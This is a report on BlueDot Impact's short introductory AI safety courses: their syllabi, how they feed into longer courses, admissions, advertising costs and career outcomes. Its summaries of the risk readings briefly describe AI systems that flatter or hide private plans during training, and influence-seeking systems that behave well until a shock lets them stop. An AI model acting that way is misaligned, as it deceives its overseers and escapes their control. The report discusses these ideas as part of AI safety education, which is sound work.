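# BlueDot Impact's short introductory courses on transformative AI

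## BlueDot Impact and its two short courses

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that offers free online courses on AI safety (how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), AI governance (the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI) and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological attack). Since late 2024 it has offered two short courses for newcomers. Intro to Transformative AI lasted five days and put students into small discussion groups. The Future of AI takes about an hour and a half, and students complete it on their own.

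Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a scale often compared to the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it matches humans at everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities instead, as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people; AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* has a similar definition. In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) prefer the term transformative AI because they find AGI poorly defined and because a system could upend society without human-level abilities. They also distinguish three degrees of change. AI might transform a single domain such as the military, spread through the economy as electricity did, or change life as deeply as industrialisation did. Only the last, which they call "radically transformative", fits the definition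 above.

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, BlueDot grew out of reading groups that began at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and its founders wanted to work on AI safety but "couldn't find where to start". One of them, the machine learning engineer Jamie Bernardi, had needed four years to reach the front of the field. In *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile for a Cambridge college magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalls deciding that newcomers needed "a faster on-ramp". The courses Bernardi then ran, under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, drew so much demand that the team founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a philanthropic seed grant. Another co-founder, Dewi Erwan, had previously headed Effective Altruism Cambridge, as Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) notes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most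 good with limited time and money.

By 2024, BlueDot's standard product was a long cohort course, which runs on fixed dates, meets live in small groups and usually requires an application. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* ran for twelve weeks at around five hours a week, or about 60 hours in all. For the first eight weeks, participants spent two to three hours a week on readings and exercises, then joined a two-hour video call with about five others and a facilitator, who led the discussion. They spent the last four weeks on a project of their own. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) gives an insider's account of a sister course of the same kind. Participants said the calls helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. But attendance fell over the weeks, some groups shrank so much that BlueDot disbanded them, and people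 who had to change group or meeting time found that frustrating.

### Intro to Transformative AI

A one-week course gives participants less time to drop out. BlueDot announced its first on 22 November 2024, ten days before it began. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024) advertised a free online course from 2 to 6 December, with three hours a day and "expert-led discussions in small cohorts". BlueDot later advertised 20 places "per course", so further rounds followed. For one in Christmas week, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* lists an application deadline of Thursday 19 December, decisions the next day and a start date of Monday 23 December. Applicants to the twelve-week governance course had usually waited a week or two for a decision.

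The AI Alignment Fast-Track was also a five-day course, meant for people who already knew some machine learning. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.) In a post advertising its December 2024 round, Dewi warned that BlueDot was "experimenting with this course format" and might not repeat it. Each day, participants studied independently for two hours and joined a 90-minute call in a group of about six. If Intro to Transformative AI used groups of that size, a round of 20 people would have had three or four groups.

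Units 2, 3 and 4 were a tight fit for three hours. BlueDot put the required readings at 80 minutes per unit, and the call took another 90, which left ten minutes for exercises. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* lists at least one set of exercises for each of these units. The 80-minute estimate also looks optimistic. One of the five required readings in unit 3 is an essay of well over 10,000 words, which would take up most of that time unless students read only extracts. Jones had already found that BlueDot often underestimated how long technical readings took on the longer alignment course.

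### What the five units taught

BlueDot Impact divided the course into five units, presumably one a day. Unit 1 covers what AI is, how developers train it and what it can do. Unit 2 covers the forces that push companies to build more powerful systems, unit 3 the possible benefits of such systems, and unit 4 the dangers, "from present harms to existential threats". In unit 5, students consider what they could contribute to AI safety. The surviving reading list includes pieces from 2025, so the first cohort must have used an earlier version.

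The required materials in the second unit of BlueDot Impact's course, *What AI systems are people building and why?*, begin with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper, which introduces the vocabulary. A BlueDot explainer covers why people are building these systems. Two interactive pieces let students compare older and newer models and watch an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the unit's boldest argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs* (2024), which measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He adds up the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and the gains from giving models tools and more freedom to act, extrapolates these trends, and finds AGI by 2027 plausible. *Prophecies of the Flood* (2025), by the business school professor Ethan Mollick, is more cautious.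 Mollick notes that insiders at AI companies have reasons to make bold forecasts, but still thinks society should prepare for the chance that they are right.

Unit 3 rests on Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that powerful AI could squeeze 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and goes on to mental health, poverty, democracy and the meaning of work. It gives a newcomer something concrete to picture, which few optimistic essays on AI do. The rest of the required list in BlueDot Impact's *The Promise of AI* is more mixed:

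- *The costs of caution* (2023), by the journalist Kelsey Piper, counts the price of delay: if AI would speed up cures, people die while the world waits for it.
- *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, takes up distribution. Altman expects AI to push the price of labour down and wealth up, and proposes taxing companies and land to pay every citizen a share.
- *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023) is a British government discussion paper, and much of it concerns risks.
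- A second chapter by Aschenbrenner describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less.

The required readings in BlueDot Impact's *The Risks of AI* begin with *Deadly by Default*. They also include BlueDot's own survey of risks, which range from discrimination and disinformation to war and loss of control. The other two readings explain how loss of control might happen. In *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares the people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run an inherited company. The child cannot tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or one with private plans, because all of them interview well.

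Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and gradually loses hold of what it wanted those measures for. In the second, training favours systems that seek influence, since seeking influence is a good way to score well, and these systems behave well until some shock lets them stop. Neither story has a single villain or a single moment of disaster, so the piece is probably most useful in a beginner's course for giving students who expect film robots a different picture.

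### Is the selection balanced?

The course is roughly balanced between the benefits and harms of AI, though its readings lean toward the harms. The units on promise and risk each get 80 minutes, and the required work includes both serious optimists and serious pessimists. But the promise unit also includes a government paper on risks and a chapter whose author considers its subject, runaway AI research, dangerous. Only three of the unit's readings make the hopeful case, and two of those are by heads of companies that sell AI. The optional lists lean further toward risk, with one reading on the promise and seven on the risks.

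The readings contain much less debate about whether transformative AI is coming soon. Of the 27 readings in these three units, only *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, openly makes the sceptical case, and BlueDot made it optional. Ramani and Wang argue from economics as much as from engineering. They say that the tasks hardest to automate limit economic growth, so even a machine that does nine-tenths of the work very well can leave total output constrained by the remaining tenth. They add that AI still faced large technical hurdles, and that regulation and habit slow the adoption of any technology. Progress since 2023 has weakened the technical part of this case most. The part about bottlenecks and adoption is still disputed, and a beginner would benefit from reading it.

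Replacing one of unit 2's six required readings with Ramani and Wang's essay would have let every group debate when transformative AI might arrive, which is one of the main things a newcomer wants to know. Still, the list is defensible, because a course called Intro to Transformative AI may take its subject for granted, and a good facilitator can present the sceptic's case in discussion.

### The Future of AI

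The Future of AI, from 2025, is a self-paced course that people take alone rather than in a group. Anyone can start immediately, without applying. BlueDot Impact (2025) planned three levels of courses and placed this one at the lowest, "open to everyone". A web page for an online event, BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*, was up by June 2025.

Students watch videos, try AI systems in the browser through interactive demonstrations, and answer reflection prompts. The site saves their progress, so they can stop and return later. Everyone who finishes receives a certificate. BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* describes it as "industry-recognized" but does not name anyone who recognises it.

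BlueDot Impact has given two different lengths for *The Future of AI*. The length was two hours in the 2025 plan, in an earlier version of the course, and in the course index still online in July 2026. By late November 2026, the course page and homepage both listed 90 minutes. BlueDot may have cut material or just re-timed the course. The 2025 event page already listed "less than 2 hours", which fits either explanation.

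BlueDot advertises the course without a list of units. The nearest thing to a syllabus is *The Future of AI Course*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website with five things students will learn: how today's AI systems work, why very powerful AI could arrive this decade, how it will affect work and daily life, the main opportunities and risks, and ways to help shape what happens. Organisers in Dubai based an in-person event, also called *The Future of AI*, on the course. They advertised similar topics and added what governments and organisations can do.

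That outline follows Intro to Transformative AI closely, at about a tenth of the length. It also has the same slant on timing, with an item on why powerful AI could come this decade but none on why it might not. BlueDot's sales pitch is more slanted still, quoting Amodei as saying that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything "shortly after 2027". A newer version, BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* as it stood on 2 December 2026, adds warnings from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, neither of whom disputes the forecast.

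### The two courses compared

| | Intro to Transformative AI | The Future of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 15 hours over five fixed days | 90 minutes (earlier, two hours), at any time |
| Admission | By application, 20 places a round | Open to all, no application |
| Live contact | Small-group discussions with a facilitator | None in the course itself; an online community |
| Feedback | From the facilitator and the group, in conversation | Reflection prompts, with no facilitator to respond |
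| Intended reader | Someone who wants to learn fast and may go on to work on AI safety | Anyone who reads the news and wonders what AI means for them |

The two courses differ most in feedback. Someone who misreads Christiano's essay before a group call has a fair chance of finding out during the call. Someone who misunderstands a video in The Future of AI can confidently answer the reflection prompt and carry on uncorrected. That may do little harm to a student who only wants an introduction to the subject, but it could do serious harm to someone about to change careers.

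The certificate requirements differ for the same reason. AI Safety Fundamentals required participants in the five-day Fast-Track to attend all five discussions and complete the readings and exercises. The certificate for The Future of AI is given for reaching the end of the course.

### What still runs in late 2026

BlueDot Impact still offers The Future of AI and directs complete newcomers to it on its homepage. It has almost certainly stopped running *Intro to Transformative AI*. That course outlasted the two Fast-Tracks, on alignment and governance, which held their last rounds in the week of 24 February 2025, and it was still open for applications that April. But in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, written for BlueDot in February 2026, Landes (2026) names four courses that the organisation was then running, and this is not one of them. It is also missing from the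 July 2026 course index and from the list of cohort courses on BlueDot's homepage in November.

BlueDot left the old course page online, which causes confusion. In May 2026 the page, *Intro to Transformative AI*, still advertised "20 spots available" and applications "on a rolling basis", with the same wording as a year earlier and no dates. Another listing on the Effective Altruism website, also titled *Intro to Transformative AI*, describes the course as self-paced. This contradicts BlueDot's own account of fixed days and facilitated groups, but the listing's text is too generic to be strong evidence against that account.

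The five-day format has done better than the course that introduced it. BlueDot now starts most people on AGI Strategy, a longer cohort course that they can take part-time over several weeks or in a single intensive week.

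## How the short courses connect to the longer ones

A short course can lead to a longer one in three ways. The provider can make it a prerequisite, recommend it but still admit people who skip it, or offer it as an easier alternative for people who are not ready to apply. None of BlueDot's current AI courses requires Intro to Transformative AI or The Future of AI. BlueDot came closest to requiring a short course for a longer one in early 2025, when it listed Intro to Transformative AI among the entry requirements for two other five-day courses.

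### The fast-track courses of early 2025

For BlueDot's older twelve-week governance course, AI Safety Fundamentals asked applicants to have five free hours a week, a reliable internet connection and webcam, and good enough English to join a discussion. For the Alignment Fast-Track, it added "Completed the Intro to Transformative AI course or equivalent" to the list. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* lists the same requirement.

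An applicant could get in without the course because the rule included the words "or equivalent". BlueDot wanted people to have a basic understanding of neural networks and of what drives AI development, and Intro to Transformative AI was one way to get it. BlueDot also suggested that people without this background "might want to apply" to the introductory course "instead", so it was an easier alternative too. BlueDot made the rule even less clear by encouraging people who matched none of its descriptions to apply anyway.

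Students who finished Intro to Transformative AI on 27 December 2024 could start the Alignment Fast-Track on 6 January. BlueDot Impact's *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI Course* recommended alignment to graduates with a strong machine learning background and governance to those who worked in AI policy. The alignment course continued from the introductory readings on risk. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, its first unit was about losing control to AI, and later units covered why alignment is difficult, how AI might help with it, and how researchers study the way AI systems "think". BlueDot also advertised an *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* for economists.

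The introductory course and one Fast-Track together took about 30 hours, half as long as the twelve-week governance course, and did not include a four-week project. Students could no longer take this route after the two Fast-Tracks ended in February 2025.

### The three-level plan

Later in 2025, BlueDot Impact announced a much larger set of courses. Its staff had been struck by OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. It did far better than experts expected on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. The staff decided that the content of their courses was "not comprehensive enough" for what was coming, and interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach instead.

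The interviewers asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to control, how fast its most advanced capabilities would reach bad actors, and whether it would help attackers more than defenders. They also asked how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training and deployment, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to spread AI development widely and make society more resilient.

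BlueDot responded with "defence in depth", an engineering principle under which several independent layers of protection back each other up. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safe control rods. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI, each of which needs different workers:

- **Prevent** the training of unacceptably dangerous models: treaty negotiators, policy designers and experts in chip security.
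- **Detect** dangerous capabilities before they cause harm: people who test models, audit them or study their inner workings.
- **Constrain** systems that have such capabilities: alignment researchers, and engineers who build controls around models.
- **Withstand** attacks that use AI: specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response.
- **Adapt** society to very capable AI: economists, governance researchers and philosophers.

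This is a sensible way to plan a curriculum when experts disagree about which safeguards will work. But it does not settle how many people each layer needs, and BlueDot acknowledged that people would argue over "how thick each one should be".

The plan also changed quickly from dozens of specialisms to a handful of broad courses. Level 1 was The Future of AI, open to everyone. Level 2 had four parallel courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers. Students would specialise in Level 3, a set of intensive programmes on particular problems within each field. BlueDot did not say students had to complete one level before starting the next.

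BlueDot said it would launch Level 2 first and complete the set over the following 12 months, but The Future of AI was online by June 2025, before AGI Strategy began. By late 2026, BlueDot had built three of the four Level 2 courses. Defensive Engineering was missing from Landes's February 2026 list of four courses and from BlueDot Impact's July index. The fourth course on Landes's list was Biosecurity, a subject BlueDot had taught since 2023. The course covers part of the "withstand" layer, including pandemics that someone might start with AI's help, but leaves out most of what a defensive engineer would need to know about computer systems.

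Level 3 has changed more. BlueDot planned specialist training, but its advanced level now mostly offers more time and more contact with other people, with less focus on narrow subjects. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists full-time courses and in-person events, including an AI Security Bootcamp that teaches practical security skills. The largest commitment is the Deep Field Fellowship, eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid for, next scheduled for 1 February to 26 March 2027. BlueDot intends it for people who have already chosen a full-time career in AI safety, both newcomers and those who know only one area and need a broader view, which is nearly the opposite of the specialist training it planned. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a similar experiment, in which 24 newcomers and people already in the field spent four days in Berkeley reading, debating and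 drafting career plans.

### AGI Strategy becomes the starting point

The 2025 plan placed AGI Strategy alongside three other courses and aimed it at leaders and entrepreneurs. As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes the course as "for anyone serious about making AI go well" and includes the line "Most people start here." The course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. In each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call with a facilitator.

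BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course has a similar syllabus to Intro to Transformative AI. Both cover the forces behind AI development and what could go wrong, and both end with what students could do. AGI Strategy has no separate unit on how AI works or on its benefits, but it adds one on strategies for dealing with very powerful AI. It is probably the successor to the older Intro to Transformative AI, with ten more hours and a stronger push towards action.

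BlueDot Impact lists an earlier version of the strategy unit, called "Defence in Depth", which took students through the layers in turn. Its replacement includes lessons on alternative strategies and objections. Judging by the titles, BlueDot used to teach mainly its own strategy and now asks students to compare strategies.

In July 2026, BlueDot Impact recommended taking AGI Strategy before its other courses and repeated the advice for its governance course. By November, the governance course had grown from 25 hours to 40, and BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* now states that "no previous BlueDot course is required". The longer course may include some of the background that AGI Strategy used to supply.

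BlueDot Impact still "strongly" recommends AGI Strategy to applicants for Technical AI Safety but does not require it. Applicants do need a basic grasp of how developers train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour self-paced course, AI Foundations, to people who lack it. AI Foundations is therefore more useful preparation for Technical AI Safety than The Future of AI is.

| Course in late 2026 | Length | What applicants need | What BlueDot suggests first |
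|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | No set background, but signs that they will act | The Future of AI, for people who have not thought seriously about AI risk |
| Frontier AI Governance | About 40 hours | No earlier course or technical qualification | Some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | The basics of how language models are trained | AGI Strategy; AI Foundations if the basics are missing |

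*Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (Ang, 2026), a post on BlueDot's blog, advises people who have not "started thinking seriously about risks from advanced AI" to take the self-paced course The Future of AI before AGI Strategy. An applicant could easily miss this advice, because the AGI Strategy page does not mention The Future of AI, and its advice to people who are unsure whether they fit is to "apply anyway".

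BlueDot once made The Future of AI a condition of entry, but only to an online event, the launch of the course's online community. According to BlueDot Impact, people could attend if they had finished the course or if BlueDot had ever admitted them to another one.

### The incubator and other next steps

AGI Strategy has also led some participants to start organisations. In autumn 2025, BlueDot Impact invited seven people to its office for what they expected to be an in-person version of the course. On the first day, staff decided to turn it into an incubator, a short programme that helps people develop an idea and found an organisation. By Friday the group had written six proposals on subjects such as data centre security and crisis simulations. Staff had wanted at least one pair of co-founders, but could tell on the first day that none of the seven would start something together.

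BlueDot planned to select participants more strictly for the November round. AGI Strategy would remain its "primary feeder". Staff would choose the course's best participants by the quality of their written problem statements, then interview them before inviting them. BlueDot was also looking for people who had already built companies. In late 2025, it reported that AGI Strategy had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million, and that BlueDot had invited a handful of them to incubator weeks.

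The link to the course is now weaker. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* now asks applicants to bring a potential co-founder, to work in or near AI safety or another field concerned with catastrophic risks, and to have some knowledge of AI safety, but it does not name a required course. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, which offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, explicitly says that applicants need not have taken a course and looks for evidence of recent work.

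Graduates have a clearer advantage when applying to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, where participants spend 25 hours on a project and meet an expert once a week. BlueDot gives priority to people who have taken Technical AI Safety, but it also considers applicants who can show that they know the same material.

### Three newcomers

The Future of AI is the obvious choice for a teacher who is curious about what AI might mean for society, since it is short and open to beginners. Teachers have also taken AGI Strategy, but BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants and prefers those already doing something about AI risk. Ang suggests that applicants ask themselves whether they care about the most advanced AI in particular, have a specific reason to take the course now, and will act on it within six months. A teacher who mainly wants to answer pupils' questions would probably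 say no to at least one of these.

The short course may be all this teacher needs. If they want more, the AGI Strategy materials are free online, and Landes explains that friends or colleagues can run their own version without asking permission. The teacher could then have a discussion group without applying, though BlueDot would not guarantee them a place on the official course afterwards.

A civil servant who wants to move into AI policy can apply directly for Frontier AI Governance, which takes six days or six weeks. BlueDot designed it partly for people with experience in policy, law or diplomacy. Participants must be ready to read critically and defend their views in discussion. BlueDot also says some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks is useful, so taking The Future of AI first could help a civil servant who has barely followed the subject, though someone who already briefs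 ministers on AI would learn little from it.

AGI Strategy would make more sense for a civil servant who is still choosing between policy and another kind of work. Taking both courses would take about 65 hours, so AGI Strategy would add a lot of time for someone who has already chosen. The governance course also draws heavily on American examples, so a civil servant outside the US would have to work out which lessons apply to their own institutions.

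The software engineer already knows how language models are trained, so they meet the knowledge requirement for Technical AI Safety and can skip AI Foundations. The Future of AI would teach them almost nothing technical. AGI Strategy could teach them more, because someone can understand training in detail without having considered who controls AI development or how it could cause a catastrophe. If those questions are entirely new to the engineer, Ang's advice to start with The Future of AI applies to them too. It takes 90 minutes, so they can find out whether the subject interests them before committing to 25 hours. An engineer who has already read widely about AI risk can reasonably apply straight to Technical AI Safety and then to the Project Sprint.

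## What is known about reach, cost and results

BlueDot has published a good deal about its longer courses, including who applies, what it costs to find them and what they do afterwards, but very little about the two short ones. No BlueDot course has public figures for every stage, from seeing an advert and clicking on it, through applying, getting a place and finishing the course, to possibly starting work in the field. The best advertising and attendance data come from the June 2024 alignment course, and the best career data from the January 2022 round.

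### How many people BlueDot has taught

BlueDot Impact has published inconsistent totals for its alumni and people trained. In early December 2026, its AGI Strategy page listed both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. In June, its page for The Future of AI had listed 8,000 alumni and 6,000 people trained, and in July its course index listed just over 5,000 people trained. BlueDot probably updates some pages later than others. Its yearly counts also vary, with 800 or 900 people for 2023 and 2,500 or 3,500 for 2024.

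It is also unclear whether these totals include people who took only The Future of AI. On its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact ties the figure of 10,000 to its cohort courses, which would exclude them, but the figure of 12,000 is not tied to them. "Trained" could mean admitted, attended or finished, and these counts can differ greatly.

Intro to Transformative AI must account for only a small part of any total of people taught. By March 2025, BlueDot was running 20-place rounds of the course almost weekly. If it had filled one every week from the launch in December 2024 to the end of April 2025, it would have taught about 400 people.

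### Who gets a place

That course was also easier to get into than BlueDot's longer ones. As of March 2025, about 60–70% of its applicants got an offer. The share was 47% for the twelve-week governance course, 28% for the twelve-week alignment course and 27% for a nine-week course on the economics of transformative AI.

BlueDot's application scores only partly predicted how participants did, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that it picks the right people. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that facilitators identified 11% of participants rated "strong yes" as especially promising, compared with 5% of the rest. But the top-rated group did hardly better on projects (14% submitted a high-quality one, compared with 12%) and no better on attendance (28% missed at most one session, compared with 30%). Jones suspects that the strongest applicants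 were keener but also busier, often with senior jobs, and that these two effects cancelled out.

The comparison covers only people whom BlueDot accepted, so it cannot show how the rejected applicants would have done. When Jones looked up a few of them, it seemed that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. The number of places also usually depended on how many facilitators BlueDot could recruit, so the acceptance rate partly reflects staffing.

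### What it costs to find applicants

BlueDot bought adverts on five platforms for the June 2024 alignment course, and Jones published the costs. The first three columns of figures below come from BlueDot, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application | Clicks that became applications | What £1,000 bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
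| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 | 2.2% | 599 clicks, 13 applications, 4 acceptances |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 | 0.15% | 5,000 clicks, 7 applications, 3 acceptances |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | None listed | 0.01% | 5,900 clicks, less than 1 application |

The percentages are conversion rates, the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. Each is the cost of a click divided by the cost of an application. For LinkedIn, £1.67 divided by £75.83 is 2.2%, or one application for every 45 clicks. On Twitter, it took about 680 clicks to get one application, and on Reddit more than 9,000. A Reddit click cost a tenth as much as a LinkedIn click but was about 200 times less likely to lead to an application, so each application cost about 20 times as much.

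On LinkedIn, BlueDot Impact could aim its adverts at narrow groups, such as machine learning professionals or technical staff who were open to changing jobs. Clicks cost more there because many other advertisers want to reach the same people, but those people were also much more likely to want a demanding course on AI alignment. BlueDot attributed part of Reddit's poor result to the weak text in its own adverts, since Reddit users pay more attention to text than to pictures. It did not advertise in this round to university students, another audience that was much cheaper to reach, because they had previously attended less and produced weaker projects.

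The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If an applicant had clicked on a LinkedIn advert but first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot Impact credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. It also reported accepting a higher share of applicants from LinkedIn than from other sources, but its own cost figures imply acceptance rates of 33% for LinkedIn and 40% for Twitter. Both rates were probably based on small numbers.

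Results also varied widely between rounds. In March 2024, BlueDot accepted only 14% of applicants from LinkedIn adverts, and a third of those accepted dropped out, about twice the average rate. Personal recommendations worked far better. According to Jones, they brought in 60% of the people accepted that spring.

These costs are a poor guide to a course that needs no application. BlueDot Impact's *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on DEV* estimates that a $1,000 campaign on DEV, a website for programmers, would bring 100,000 views, 200 clicks, 8 visits to the application form and 1.2 applications. The Future of AI has no application form, so a casual Reddit user might start it straight away even if they would never apply for the alignment course.

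BlueDot would need to know the short course's cost per starter and per finisher, but it has published neither. If one Twitter click in ten led someone to start the course and one starter in five finished, each finisher would cost £10 in advertising. Both rates are invented, and different ones could easily make the cost £2 or £50.

### What each student costs

BlueDot Impact put the cost of its January 2022 alignment course at roughly £440 per student. The figure for 2023 was £1,200, and in June 2024 BlueDot Impact expected it to fall to £550 that year.

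One likely reason for the rise is that BlueDot spent 2023 building things it could reuse. BlueDot says it redesigned the alignment course, created courses on governance and pandemics, and built its own course platform and video-call system. The expected fall came from spreading costs over more students. Training 800 people in 2023 cost about £960,000, at £1,200 each. Training the 3,000 expected in 2024 would have cost £1.65 million, at £550 each, so BlueDot planned to teach almost four times as many people for about 70% more money.

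Whether BlueDot managed this depends on which student total for 2024 is right. If it spent £1.65 million, the cost per student was about £470 with 3,500 students and £660 with 2,500. It has not published a separate cost for either short course. Each extra student on The Future of AI must cost very little to teach, because there is no facilitator to pay and no application to read, but BlueDot still has to write, update and advertise the course.

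### Who finishes

Jones found that 67% of participants in the June 2024 alignment course attended session 8, 50% submitted a project, and 28% produced a project that BlueDot rated as high quality. In the March 2024 course, 71% attended session 8, but only 36% submitted a project and 15% produced a high-quality one.

BlueDot had given people more support with their projects in between, by keeping them in the same groups, giving them templates for proposals and write-ups, and having them set goals and report back to each other. Jones was not certain that this caused the improvement, but many participants named accountability as the main benefit of the project sessions. People who take The Future of AI on their own don't have a group to report to.

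Large free online courses that people take alone have much lower completion rates than BlueDot's cohorts, and typically a fifth or fewer of enrolled students finish. Most of those courses last for weeks, though, and far more people can finish a 90-minute course like The Future of AI. But that course is also open to people whom BlueDot has found less likely to keep going. On the March 2024 alignment course, working professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5, even though BlueDot had tried to select committed high-school students.

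BlueDot does not appear to have published a completion rate for either short course, or the share of students who later applied for a longer one. It could probably calculate both figures for The Future of AI from its certificate records and its application forms, which ask people where they heard about the longer courses.

### What graduates do next

BlueDot's most detailed evidence on careers comes from its 2022 alignment course, for which it received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Two years later, BlueDot searched for those 342 people online and sent them a survey. It estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety when it accepted them and that 123 were doing so more or less full-time by then. BlueDot reports this as a rise from 5% to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

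A course's counterfactual effect is the difference between what people did after taking it and what they would have done without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot measure that, and there are good reasons to think it overstates the effect by a lot here. Of the 105 people who entered the field after the course, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The field was also growing. ChatGPT came out ten months after the course began, and by 2024 BlueDot Impact saw "far more opportunities" for graduates. Some of the 85 would surely have found jobs in the field anyway.

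BlueDot recognised this and made a much smaller claim about the course's effect. It believes that most of the other 20 entrants, who had planned a different career or none at all, would not be in AI safety without the course. Those 20 are about 6% of the people who got an offer. BlueDot also says that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner, but does not estimate how much sooner.

If all 20 entered the field because of the course, the cost was about £7,500 each (342 students at £440, divided by 20). That would be cheap for a new full-time worker in a field short of people. But the estimate relies on BlueDot's own reading of old career plans and survey answers, and people who credit a course with changing their lives may be more likely to answer its survey. BlueDot also did not track attendance in 2022, so it cannot check whether people who attended every session changed career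 more often than those who stopped coming.

The 108 applicants who did not get an offer could have served as a rough comparison group. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar. BlueDot does not seem to have published either comparison. In its June 2024 funding appeal, it repeated the rise from 5% to 37% without the estimate of 20.

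None of these results can be applied to The Future of AI. BlueDot selected the 2022 participants from applicants, and they spent weeks discussing alignment in a group, where some met future collaborators. Someone who watches videos for 90 minutes may not be considering a career change. Intro to Transformative AI was closer to the 2022 course, but it was much shorter, and BlueDot has not published a career study of its graduates.

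In November 2026, BlueDot Impact stated on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It gave no date, sample or method for the figure there, and did not explain what makes a role impactful. It is also unclear whether the 25% includes people who already had such a job, or whether someone with a certificate from The Future of AI counts as a graduate.

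The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the homepage. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but according to the same page "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well, so BlueDot's graduates would make up a very large part of the field. The 25% more likely covers a smaller group of graduates or a broad range of jobs. A rate measured after six months also does not solve two problems Jones raised in 2024, when calling it "very difficult" to measure the courses' effect directly: graduates often need more training before they can contribute, and BlueDot cannot easily tell how much of their success it caused.

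## Mass awareness or selective cohorts

A short, free course on AI can inform the public or find future specialists. Informing the public may be worthwhile even if nobody changes career. BlueDot has pursued both aims at once. In a spring 2025 job advert, it said it planned to "bring AI Safety education to millions" and to place 1,000 people in high-impact jobs in the same year.

The Future of AI could serve either aim, but success would look different for each, and counting certificates would not measure either. Suppose 10,000 people finish the course and ten of them later work in AI safety. A recruiter would ask how many of the ten would have done so anyway, and what it cost to find the rest. Someone who wants an informed public would care more about the other 9,990, and would test what they understood, how much they remembered six months later, and whether it affected how they vote or what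 they do at work.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of wide outreach point to the field's small size. In 2025, BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the world would need 100,000 by 2030. To get there, the field would have to more than double every year. In October 2026, Dewi estimated "two to three thousand" in a podcast on BlueDot's blog, so the field had grown by half at most. As of early 2025, the largest conference on catastrophic risks from AI had drawn about 1,000 people, while the biggest neuroscience conferences draw about 25,000.

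These comparisons show that few people do this work, but not that the field could use many more straight away. That depends on whether anyone can train, manage and pay them.

Breadth also appeals to people who distrust selection. Jones has spoken to applicants BlueDot rejected and been excited about them. Some simply write poor applications. BlueDot has also accepted people on their third or fourth try, though Jones says they had improved by then, so the earlier rejections may have been fair.

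An open course does little to correct such mistakes. Anyone can take The Future of AI, but no facilitator meets its students, so BlueDot is no more likely to notice a gifted student than if it had rejected them. More careful selection might help more. According to another job advert, BlueDot used an AI evaluator to cut the staff time for reviewing 1,000 applications from ten days to two. Staff could use some of the saved time to interview borderline applicants.

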